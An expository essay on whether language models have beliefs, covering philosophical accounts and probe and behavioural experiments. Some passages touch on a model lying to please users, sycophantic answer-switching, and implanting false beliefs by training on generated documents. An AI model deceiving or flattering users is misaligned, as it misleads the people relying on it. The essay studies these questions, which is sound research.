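In 1982, the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition on having thoughts, known as the generality constraint. Roughly, a thinker who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G she has a concept of, and that b is F, for every object b she can think about. For example, someone who can think that the kitchen is cold, and who has the concepts of the cellar and of dampness, must also be able to think that the cellar is cold and that the kitchen is damp. The constraint doesn't apply to combinations that make no sense, such as the thought that the cellar is divisible by three.

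McCarthy's thermostat doesn't meet the constraint. We describe its state with a sentence that contains the words "room" and "cold", but nothing in the thermostat corresponds to either word separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical organism with one state that indicates that P and another that indicates that both P and Q, where the two states have no part in common. Both states might be perfectly accurate, but the organism couldn't build new thoughts out of their parts.

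The philosopher Jerry Fodor observed a related pattern in human thought, which he called systematicity. Anyone who can think that the philosopher Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. Fodor was describing how thinkers normally are, whereas Evans was stating a requirement for having a thought. Neither claim depends on thoughts resembling sentences, since a map that can show a river north of a mountain can also show the mountain north of the river.

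Some evidence suggests that language models have such structure. Chalmers reports that Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find people's names in a model's activations and another to find countries, then used a third to match each name with a country. This let them assemble propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." The method worked only for kinds of proposition they had chosen in advance, so it falls well short of showing that the model can recombine everything it represents.

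The constraint may be too strict for animals. Suppose a bird remembers exactly where it has hidden its seeds and returns to them when hungry. It recognises other birds, but can't represent any of them as being in one of those places. The bird would fail the constraint, yet it still seems to believe that there are seeds under the hedge. The constraint applies equally to suppositions and desires, so we can't use it to determine which attitude a thinker has.

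### Schwitzgebel's superficialism

These requirements leave open whether a belief is an inner state that meets them or just a pattern in what a creature does. Schwitzgebel argues for the second view in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. He calls it superficialism because it makes belief depend entirely on facts near the surface, not on brain states or low-level architecture.

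On Schwitzgebel's account, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted by them, and to think less of the taste of a friend who wears them. These dispositions hold only when nothing interferes, since she might keep quiet if a sensitive friend has just bought a pair. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. Being an extravert is just having a certain pattern of dispositions, even though something in the extravert's brain explains why she has them.

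A representationalist, by contrast, identifies the belief with an inner representation, or with having one that plays the right role. Schwitzgebel tests the two views on an alien whose insides are as different from ours as possible. It recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would buy a pair only as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most people would say it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. They would not say this of someone built just like us who had no tendency to avoid or criticise the dungarees.

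He adds that if we said humans "believe" and aliens "schmelieve", we would soon want a third word for what the two have in common. That word would be more useful than the other two, because we usually care about what someone will do, feel and infer, and seldom about how she is built.

Representationalists can reply that beliefs cause behaviour, and that only an inner state can do that. Schwitzgebel answers that we also say a glass broke because it was fragile, though fragility is a disposition. Representationalists can also point to regularities that psychologists have found in how beliefs work. Shevlin describes Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, in which people acquire beliefs automatically and feel discomfort when evidence counts against them.

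Language models probably don't meet such conditions. But Shevlin thinks this matters mainly if we want to explain human psychology, and that for cognition in general we should look for something more abstract. Insects, for example, can see even though they have a different kind of light-sensitive cell from ours.

If superficialism is right, a belief is made up of dispositions, so probing can't find one inside a model. An activation might still help cause those dispositions, and so be evidence for the belief.

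The two views also differ over hidden beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a man in Moscow in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but never says so. Schwitzgebel can count this as a belief, because the man privately has thoughts against the purges and would speak out if it were safe. But suppose a model has no conscious experience and would act in every possible situation as though bats were blind. Suppose also that one of its internal states marks "Bats are blind" as false, but affects only other internal states. A representationalist could say that the model secretly believes bats are not blind, but a superficialist could not.

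### Consciousness and belief*

For Schwitzgebel, the dispositions that make up a belief include dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise or inner speech. He thinks a being with no experiences would be at best a borderline believer. To support this, he imagines someone who behaves as though she finds plaid dungarees hideous but is inwardly delighted whenever she sees them. We would hesitate to say that she believes they are hideous.

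This case shows that experiences can count against a belief, but not that a belief needs them. Shevlin points out that psychologists often refer to unconscious attitudes and motives, and that animal researchers explain behaviour psychologically without assuming that the animals are conscious. A weaker requirement, closer to Stich's, is that the believer could become conscious of what she believes. Either requirement makes it very hard to determine whether AI systems have beliefs, because the answer would depend on whether they are conscious, and Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree about that for a long time.

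He therefore introduces another notion, belief*, which requires the right dispositions but no experience. A language model believes* that p if it meets roughly these conditions:

- It consistently outputs p, or something to the same effect, when someone asks about p.
- It often does so when p is relevant to another question.
- It rarely denies p, denies what obviously follows from p, or says that it doesn't know.
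- It commonly draws the obvious consequences of p and its other beliefs* when they matter to its answer.
- It remains stable in all this unless it receives new evidence against p.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, but ended the same reply with cobalt, which is correct. He concluded that models of that time probably had no beliefs* about such matters, but perhaps did believe* that Paris is the capital of France.

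Schwitzgebel also imagines a nursing robot that goes to the drawer where it left a patient's pills, after someone has secretly moved them. People would naturally say that the robot thinks the pills are still there, and he expects that they will eventually call this a belief without qualification.

### Chalmers's generalized attitudes

Chalmers's generalized propositional attitudes are an even less demanding alternative, since a thermostat can have them. He wants researchers to be free to refine or replace ordinary categories such as belief and desire. The contents of generalized attitudes need not resemble sentences. For example, Chalmers counts a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings, which can be right or wrong, as one.

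This lets researchers ask whether a state that represents "The loan will fail" works as a prediction, a goal or a supposition without first settling whether the system has a mind. It also lets them compare language models with animals and simple machines in the same terms.

The disadvantage is that we can infer much less from a generalized belief than from an ordinary one. If a colleague believes that a bridge is unsafe, we expect her to avoid it, warn others and change her mind if an engineer shows her that it is sound. A system with a generalized belief that the bridge is unsafe might do all of this or only switch on a warning light. We also can't infer that the system can lie about the bridge, or that its belief bears on its moral standing.

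We can describe a state by saying which features of belief it has and to what degree. Shevlin suggests dimensions such as how well the state responds to evidence, how freely it enters into inferences, and how much emotion it involves. A chess computer's states respond to the position on the board but are of no use outside the game, whereas a language model's states cover almost every subject people write about.

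We could use such a profile to answer many practical questions about a system, but not to determine how much of each feature a belief requires. If that is partly a matter of terminology, as Dretske thinks, two researchers could agree on a model's entire profile and still disagree about whether it believes that Toronto is in Canada.

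## Belief and content by best interpretation

Philosophers called interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs we would ascribe to it in the interpretation that makes the best sense of it as a whole. Representationalists instead look for beliefs among the system's inner states. On the interpretationist view, a model could believe that Toronto is in Canada without having any single state that tracks this.

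When a woman takes an umbrella from the stand, we might explain this by saying that she believes it is raining and wants to stay dry. But she might be returning the umbrella to a neighbour. If she also puts on boots and cancels a picnic, only the first explanation fits everything she does. Schwitzgebel's superficialism also makes belief a matter of such patterns in behaviour, but interpretationists add that a system's beliefs and desires must together make its actions reasonable.

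### Interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson, who devised the Swampman case, developed his version of this view from a thought experiment by W. V. Quine. A linguist arrives among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai!" The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that the linguist knows neither what the man's sentences mean nor what he believes, and that which sentences he accepts depends on both. The man might mean that there is a rabbit, or he might mistake rabbits for teapots and mean that there is a teapot.

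Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that someone interpreting an unfamiliar language has to work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together. To do so, she assumes that his beliefs are largely consistent and that he believes what she would believe in his position. These assumptions are known as principles of charity. If he says "Gavagai" when a rabbit is in view, she would believe in his position that there is a rabbit, so she tentatively takes "Gavagai" to mean "There is a rabbit".

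Davidson thought interpretation requires charity, because if the linguist found too little consistency in what someone said, there would be nothing to interpret. Charity still lets her ascribe a false belief when everything else she knows about the speaker makes that more reasonable. This helps with the farmer whose state H tracks "horse or distant cow at night" better than it tracks horses. Suppose the farmer walks up to the cow with a saddle and is surprised when it moos. That makes sense if she believed it was a horse, but not if she only believed it was a horse or a cow.

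Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and the workings of his brain. Lewis asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, rather than how anyone could find out. He answers that Karl has the beliefs and desires that best fit the principles of common-sense psychology.

Lewis lists six principles, and two matter most here. His principle of charity allows for errors that we would have made with Karl's evidence and training. Roughly, the same way of reasoning must lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. According to the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. The action he performs should have the highest expected utility of those open to him. An action's expected utility is the average value to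 him of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks they are.

Lewis (1983) adds in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that we should interpret Karl as a member of a kind. Suppose a certain hardware state in one model of pocket calculator stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. In a faulty calculator of that model, the state may not have its usual effects, but we would still say that the number is in the register. Similarly, Karl may have a belief because he is in a state that amounts to that belief in other people, even if we would never ascribe it to him if we considered him alone.

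Lewis allows that beliefs can be inner states, and even suggests identifying some attitudes with physical states. But on his account, a state is a belief because of its place in the best interpretation of the whole kind, not just because of what it tracks.

### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. We can rely on a thing's design, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. Or we can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to further its goals. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way is a believer,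 and it has the beliefs that the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

Dennett doesn't count a lectern as a believer, even though treating it as one can give a correct prediction. If we say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we can predict that it won't move. He excludes it because we already knew that it wouldn't move and made up the belief to fit.

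Dennett considers it an objective fact that the intentional stance works on people, even if physics could predict everything they do. On his view, whether people are believers doesn't depend on an observer's ignorance of physics. He imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street, including how a broker's fingers will move when he telephones an order for 500 shares. Countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and Martians who didn't notice this would miss a real pattern.

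Dennett distinguishes this pattern in behaviour from a possible second pattern inside the brain, in which each belief is a separate state with parts like the words of a sentence. He expects something loosely like this to be true of people, but doesn't think it follows from the success of the intentional stance. Researchers who use probes are looking for something like the second pattern, but the pattern in behaviour could exist even if they never found an internal one.

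### The chess program and its queen

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually chase the queen around the board. But according to Dennett, the rival program contained no explicit representation that meant anything like "I should get my queen out early."

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways a chess program could come to move its queen early. The program might consider its pieces in order of value, starting with the lowest, and stop when it finds an acceptable move. If its standard for an acceptable move favours attack, few early moves by the lesser pieces will meet it, and the program will often reach the queen. Or its tactics for controlling the centre might be so weak that good opponents can attack its knights, which only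 the queen can then protect. The early queen moves would then depend partly on how opponents play.

Researchers could search a chess program for a state that means "the queen should come out early" and find none, even though they can predict its moves well by ascribing that thought to it. If Dennett is right that successful prediction is enough for belief, then a discrete tracking state is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

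Cummins denies that the chess program believes it should get its queen out early. He would deny it even if the program's code contained that instruction, since following a rule isn't the same as believing it. A rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, but has no beliefs about stretching. The program does represent where the pieces are and can reason from this. Cummins holds that a belief must be usable as a premise in this way and open to revision in light of evidence, and the program's preference for early queen moves is neither.

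This disagreement is smaller than it looks. Someone who believed in bringing the queen out early would also recommend it to others, and might reconsider after losing a hundred games that way. If the program would do neither, attributing the belief to it lets us predict its moves but not much else, and an interpretationist could also deny that the program has the belief.

The case for beliefs without separate states is stronger for people. A woman who has never considered whether her kitchen contains fewer than a million chairs surely believes that it does. She would bet on it and could draw conclusions from it. But it is implausible that her brain contains one state for this belief, another for "fewer than two million" and so on. A representationalist can reply that she starts to believe it only when someone asks and she infers it from what she knows about her kitchen. This reply implies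 that people believe much less than we ordinarily say they do.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used nine language models to test an idea close to Dennett's. The idea is that if a model has a degree of belief about something, an observer who can infer that degree from some of the model's answers should be able to predict its other answers.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model received a patient's profile and had to assess whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. In the third, the model had to predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

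For every case, Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 kinds of output. Three were probability judgements, given as a number, on a verbal scale and as one of five ranges. The other 13 were decisions. In one prompt, for example, they told the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 10%. In another, they offered it a bet that gained nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. In a third, they said that missing a case was nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient. All three prompts should lead to the same decision, because each makes "yes" the better answer when the probability is above 10%.

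Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 outputs for a case. They call z a latent variable because an observer can't see it directly and has to infer it from the outputs. For a yes-or-no decision j, they used the formula

logit P(yes | z) = α + β logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

α and β differ for each kind of decision, and Smolin and Wilder estimated them from a training set of cases. β has to be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The larger β is, the more sharply the model switches from "no" to "yes" as z rises. For example, if β is 2 and α is 4.39, the probability of a "yes" is 18% when z is 0.05, 50% when z is 0.1 and 83% when z is 0.2. To set the scale of z, Smolin and Wilder assumed that the probability a model states equals z on average.

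For new cases, they inferred z from the three judgements of probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, while less capable ones did much worse. Allowing two latent numbers instead of one made no detectable difference.

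For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate even when Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula from two of the domains and tested it on the third. A single stated probability was enough to recover over 90% of the predictive success. Weaker models were more sensitive to the wording of the question. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently.

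This is good evidence that the strongest models behave coherently in decisions of this kind. But a simple formula that calculated a patient's risk from age and blood pressure and compared it with the threshold in each prompt would also do very well in the first domain. Few people would say that such a formula believed anything about the patient. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. They didn't examine activations, so their results don't show whether anything inside the models corresponds to z.

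### A giant table of answers

The philosopher Ned Block raised a more general objection to judging minds by behaviour. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and outputs the next line. Its replies could be as sensible as a person's, but it only looks them up, so most people would deny that it believes what it outputs.

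Nobody could build this machine, because even with just ten possible remarks at each of 100 turns, it would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett points out that even a small increase in what a system has to deal with can multiply its internal complexity many times over. He infers that brains must rely on compact principles that apply to new situations. Any real system that behaved as sensibly in as many situations would presumably have to do the same, so its behaviour would be evidence that it wasn't using a table.

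A much smaller table can pass a limited test. A file of 24,000 recorded answers, one for each of Smolin and Wilder's 16 outputs in 1,500 cases, would get the same score as the model that produced them, but it would be useless for the next patient. This is a reason to test models on new cases and new kinds of decision, though Block's complete table would pass those tests too.

An interpretationist could accept that the complete table would have beliefs, or could add a condition about how the system produces its behaviour. Lewis's account allows such a condition, because his physical facts include what causes what inside Karl, and he describes the beliefs that govern behaviour as "in the head". In the table, someone could change the entry for whether Toronto is in Canada without affecting the entry for whether a traveller from Toronto to Montreal needs a passport, whereas a person uses the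 same knowledge to answer both questions. Adding this condition makes inner organisation relevant to belief again, although the shared cause of the answers could be spread over many parts of the system instead of being one state that a probe could find.

### Rival interpretations

Suppose the table isn't a problem because we are dealing with a real model. There may still be several ways to interpret it. Take a bet that gains g points if the patient has kidney disease and loses one point if not. If the model gives the disease a probability of p, it should accept the bet when

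g × p / (1 − p) > 1.

Suppose it accepts exactly the bets that offer more than four points. We could say that it gives the disease a probability of 20%, since p / (1 − p) is then 1/4. Or we could say that it gives the disease a probability of 33%, which makes p / (1 − p) equal to 1/2, but cares only half as much about points it gains as about points it loses. Both interpretations predict the same response to every such bet.

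Smolin and Wilder avoid this ambiguity by tying z to the probabilities the model states. But this assumes the model usually states what it believes, which is already part of an interpretation. In a blog post, Wilder observes that any behaviour makes sense if we ascribe bizarre enough beliefs and desires, and concludes that we need some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe.

A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, raises this problem for Chalmers's "thought log", the running list of an AI system's attitudes. If incompatible sets of beliefs and desires fit a system equally well, there may be no unique list, and the entries will depend partly on the interpreter's choices. In that case, the abstract concludes, researchers must either reject interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

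Interpretationists can reply that human beliefs are indeterminate in the same way. Davidson accepted that several interpretations of a speaker might do equally well, but compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The same temperature is real whether we describe it as 68°F or 20°C. Lewis suggests that where the best interpretations conflict, we could ascribe only what they have in common. In the betting example, the model considers the same one of two patients more likely to be ill under both interpretations, so a thought log could include that comparison but not an exact probability.

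If this kind of indeterminacy doesn't stop people from having beliefs, it can't by itself stop AI systems from having them. But it may be much greater for AI systems. Dennett thinks serious rival interpretations are negligible in practice for people, because our connections with our surroundings are so varied. A simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank just as well as the temperature of a room, so little ties its states to temperature. If it could also detect people shivering, work out from a map that it was in a cold place, and buy its own fuel, it would be much harder to find another use for it. A model that only reads and writes text produces plenty of behaviour to interpret, but it has fewer kinds of connection with its surroundings than a person does.

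It is also harder to say what a model ought to want. With people, interpreters can start from desires for food, comfort and the absence of pain, but they have no similar starting point for a language model. This matters in a case Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, in which language models may behave very differently after a small change in wording, making it hard to ascribe stable beliefs to them. One response is that each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs. Another is that a single agent wants to please its users and therefore sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

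Suppose a model agrees with one user that bats are blind and with another that they are not. If each conversation is a separate agent, both may be sincere. If there is one agent that wants to please, it has lied to at least one user. Whether anyone lied depends on which interpretation is right, so the two don't just describe the same facts differently, as two temperature scales do. Evidence from activations might favour one of them. For example, researchers might find that the same state marks "Bats are blind" as false in both conversations and guides the model's answers whenever there is nobody to please. Lewis's interpreter could use this evidence, since it is among the physical facts.

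### Which entity holds the belief

Several things could be the believer. Wilder mentions the trained model alone, the model together with a developer's instructions, and the model together with an entire conversation. The believer could also be a persona, a character that the model plays. Wilder asks whether a model that plays several characters is just a platform for simulating different agents or also an underlying agent with its own beliefs.

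Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who asks a model for poetry one day and plays chess with it in a new conversation the next. It may be simplest to treat the model as two agents, since the one playing chess is trying to win and has no interest in poetry. These agents would be short-lived, though. As Goldstein and Levinstein also note, each session usually begins without memory of earlier ones, so the beliefs an agent forms don't accumulate as a person's do.

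Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's beliefs differ between conversations about the same case. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate passages of reasoning about a case. The models could mention a probability in these passages, but the researchers didn't ask for one. Continuing from each passage, they then asked how probable the disease, the werewolf or the experimental result was, and sampled five independent answers. They did this for 30 cases in each domain.

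Answers that followed the same passage of reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different passages. Typically, about half of the variance in the answers to a case depended on which passage they followed. A model's views about a case therefore develop as it reasons, and can develop differently in different conversations.

The branches still had a lot in common. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder had the models write 20 passages for each case and collected all 16 outputs after each passage. To some extent, they could predict a model's decisions after one passage from its probability judgements after another, and its judgements from its decisions. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the decisions and judgements followed the same passage.

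The variation between branches doesn't show that there are many believers. A person may also answer a difficult question differently on two days, and we don't count her as two people. But she can remember her first answer and notice the conflict. A model normally can't access one conversation from another, so it can't use one to correct the other. This is a reason to ascribe a belief formed in a conversation to that conversation, where we can expect it to be consistent with the model's other conclusions and to change with new evidence. The trained model is a better candidate for holding beliefs that hardly vary between conversations, such as that Toronto is in Canada.

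Lewis uses a single scheme to assign beliefs to all members of a kind, but the beliefs it assigns depend on each member's state at the time. For language models, the scheme could cover every conversation with the same trained model and still assign different beliefs when the activations differ.

The branching test didn't compare personas, but a similar test could. Researchers could ask a model about the luminiferous aether while it played Darwin, and again after telling it to drop the role. If they had to infer one degree of belief to predict Darwin's answers and another to predict the model's answers outside the role, they would have a reason to ascribe the first to the persona. They would still have to decide whether the persona really believed in the aether or the model was only pretending to.

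## What probe experiments show about belief

If a person prefers a bet that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow to one that pays a dollar if it snows, we can infer that she thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this method works well for language models, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs among a model's internal states, and propose four standards for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

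### The four standards

A state is accurate if what a probe reads from it is mostly right on matters where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Accuracy matters because beliefs should help explain a model's success. If a model gives good travel advice because of its beliefs about where cities are, the states we identify as those beliefs should usually be right about cities. Accuracy alone is not enough for belief, though. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate on plain statements but failed on negated ones, so what they read was not coherent.

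Coherence requires the readings to be consistent. If the state marks a statement as true, it should mark the negation as false, and "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "The dog is to the left of the cup". The readings should also be consistent for combinations, such as two statements joined by "and". Theories of rational belief require this kind of consistency, and a measurement of belief shouldn't depend on how we phrase the question. If a model marked "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than seven" as false, we couldn't say what it believed. But a state can be coherent and still often wrong, as it would be if it marked statements as true whenever they were true according to Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

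Uniformity means that the same way of reading the model's state works for every subject. A direction that separates true from false statements about cities should also do so for numbers and plants, with true statements always on the same side. The reason for this standard is mostly practical. Researchers want to know what models believe about questions that nobody can answer yet, so they need a probe that still works outside the subjects on which they tested it. A model that has one truth direction for cities and another for numbers, and relies on both, meets the standard of use but not that of uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation.

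Use means that the model relies on the state, as one relies on a belief, to work out what to output. This is a standard for belief because beliefs guide action. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the state. An accurate state can fail this standard, as Othello-GPT's board does late in the game, when the model has already computed its move. Use is hard to test in general, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would give different answers.

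All four standards come in degrees. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, and Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold. The better a state meets the standards, the more useful they think it is to regard it as belief-like. They also leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, so their standards don't require beliefs to respond to new evidence.

### Charity and false beliefs

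The accuracy standard resembles the principle of charity, since a state counts as belief-like only if it is mostly right. Herrmann and Levinstein accept the comparison, but they apply charity only to suitable questions. An interpreter would start by assuming that a stranger is right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy. Similarly, a test set should contain settled matters that the model's training texts covered well, and leave out statements like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct".

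The accuracy standard could still exclude a thinker who is wrong about nearly everything. Suppose a developer trains a model only on texts from an invented world where Toronto is in Brazil and penguins can fly. The model's states might meet the other three standards but fail on accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable given the training data instead, which is closer to Lewis's version of charity. They decided against it because it is much harder to work out what someone who had read most of the internet should believe than to check what is true. But they allow that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially written texts.

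For ordinary models, the standard allows false beliefs outside the test set. Researchers can first find a state that is accurate on settled matters, then look for statements on which it is wrong. However, many of the false beliefs found this way may be probe errors. Suppose a model has true beliefs about 1,900 of 2,000 statements and false beliefs about the other 100, and the probe misreads 5% of each group. It will correctly identify 95 false beliefs and report another 95 that the model doesn't have.

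Researchers therefore need other evidence that a false reading reflects what the model believes. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) provides some by examining when models take back their answers. According to the probes, models tended to represent the answers they stood by as correct and the ones they took back as incorrect, even when this didn't match the facts. Steering a model towards "correct" suppressed retractions, and steering it towards "incorrect" made them much more likely. If a model represents its wrong answer as correct and stands by it, a false belief is a better explanation than a probe error.

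### Testing the standards on language models

Mendozza and Søgaard tested language models against all four standards. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the activations passed between layers and on those of individual attention heads.

- **Accuracy:** large models distinguished strongly between true and false statements.
- **Use:** steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour.
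- **Coherence:** the results were moderate across models. The tests used calibrated probes, whose probabilities should match how often they are right, and also tried probes on datasets other than the ones they had learned from.
- **Uniformity:** probes trained on varied data found truth directions that stayed consistent from one subject to another.

The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that they fit some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of.

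The uniformity result doesn't establish what the consistent direction is. A probe trained on many subjects might find one direction that the model relies on for all of them, or a mixture of several directions, each of which the model relies on for a single subject. A mixture would meet the standard of uniformity but not the standard of use.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this possibility. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction (such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one kind also worked well on the others. Ying and colleagues then removed directions from the activations one after another, which let them separate directions that worked for every kind of statement from directions that worked for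 only one.

Ying and colleagues tested the effect of these directions in a smaller Llama model with 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, steering along the specific directions made the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, while steering along the general direction made it about 7% less likely. These effects are small, and they suggest that the general direction did badly because it mixed facts with the model's tendency to agree with users. But the result shows that if researchers find that a model uses one direction and that a different direction is uniform, they can't credit both properties to the same belief-like state.

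A direction that marks statements about fiction as true may be too general to mark beliefs about the world. Someone who accepts that Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor believes something about a novel, not about a real journey. If the same direction marks both this statement and "Toronto is in Canada" as true, something else in the model has to represent which one is about the real world.

Ying and colleagues' probes did little better than guessing on a sixth set of cases, in which the model appeared to change its answer to please a user. The model first answered a science question, then received it again from a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a different answer. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to that answer as a lie. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so the model may sometimes have changed its mind, and a probe that detected no lie in those cases would have been right.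 Labelling every switch a lie requires assuming what the model believes, which is what the probe is meant to find out.

### How well beliefs hold together

A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also give some support to "Oslo is in Sweden". Its belief about Oslo would then be less secure than its belief about Paris, even though a probe would give both true statements the same score. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) proposes a way to measure this difference.

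Their probe divides its confidence among "true", "false" and "neither". The last is for statements such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", where both names are invented. They count a statement as a belief of the model if "true" gets the highest probability, and as a disbelief if "false" does. For a belief P, they take every other statement x that the model doesn't disbelieve, give the model the sentence "Given x, P", and use the probe to estimate Pr(P | x), the probability that this conditional is true. The stability of P is

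γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of all x),

where t is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs. If a model doesn't disbelieve 500 other statements about cities, and "Toronto is in Canada" stays above t alongside 440 of them, its stability is 0.88.

Dies and colleagues measured stability in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's own probability accounted for less than half of the variation in stability, and the same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or unstable across models.

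They also checked whether the probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" were consistent with each other. At most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly consistent for any combination of model and subject. The test leaves very little room for error, so this result is less bad than it sounds. In the logic they use, "Given x, P" has the same truth value as P unless x is false, in which case it is neither true nor false. If P has a 95% probability of being true and x has a 1% probability of being false, the conditional's probability of being true must be between 94% and 95%, so a reading of 96% would fail.

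Dies and colleagues also calculated how much the probabilities would have to change to become consistent. The typical adjustment was 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. These small distances are weaker evidence of coherence than they seem, because most statements about cities are unrelated, so a model that ignored x and treated "Given x, P" just like P would still be nearly consistent. Related pairs, such as the two statements about Oslo, are a better test of whether a model connects its beliefs.

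Stability was somewhat related to behaviour. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability, then challenged the model about each one three times. In 10 of the 12 models, for each of the three subjects, the model's confidence moved more on average for the less stable beliefs. But the differences were small, and were clearly greater than zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

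Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) applied more pressure in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, using branching arguments against basic commitments in subjects such as geography and mathematics. Most models failed to keep a stable view of the world. Some recent ones held out better but eventually gave up key commitments too. If a model ends up agreeing that Toronto is not in Canada, its belief may have changed, or only its answer. A probe reading at each stage of the argument could help to distinguish these, because if only the answer has changed, the model's internal state might still mark the original statement as true. Holding out is not always a good sign either, since Dies and colleagues point out that a mistaken judgement that resists all counterevidence would be highly stable.

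### Facts implanted by training

Training texts and the facts usually agree, so a state that tracks one also tracks the other. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, separated the two by training models on documents that made false claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had a language model write tens of thousands of documents set in a world where this was true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

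Slocum and colleagues did this separately for 24 false claims, which ranged from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity. For comparison, they put the claims in the model's prompt and tried a method that edits selected weights. The weight edits seldom produced anything like a coherent belief.

Trained and prompted models both applied most of the false claims in new situations. The tests for the cake claim included writing software for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Slocum and colleagues also challenged the claims, either by telling the models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged, while trained models usually kept it unless it contradicted basic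 knowledge.

A truth probe trained on general knowledge classified most of the false claims as true, and the facts they replaced as false, in both the prompted and the trained models. It gave the same result for a model that would soon give up the claim as for one that would defend it. This is direct evidence that a model doesn't necessarily believe a claim that a probe classifies as true, at least if beliefs should persist when the model is asked to reconsider.

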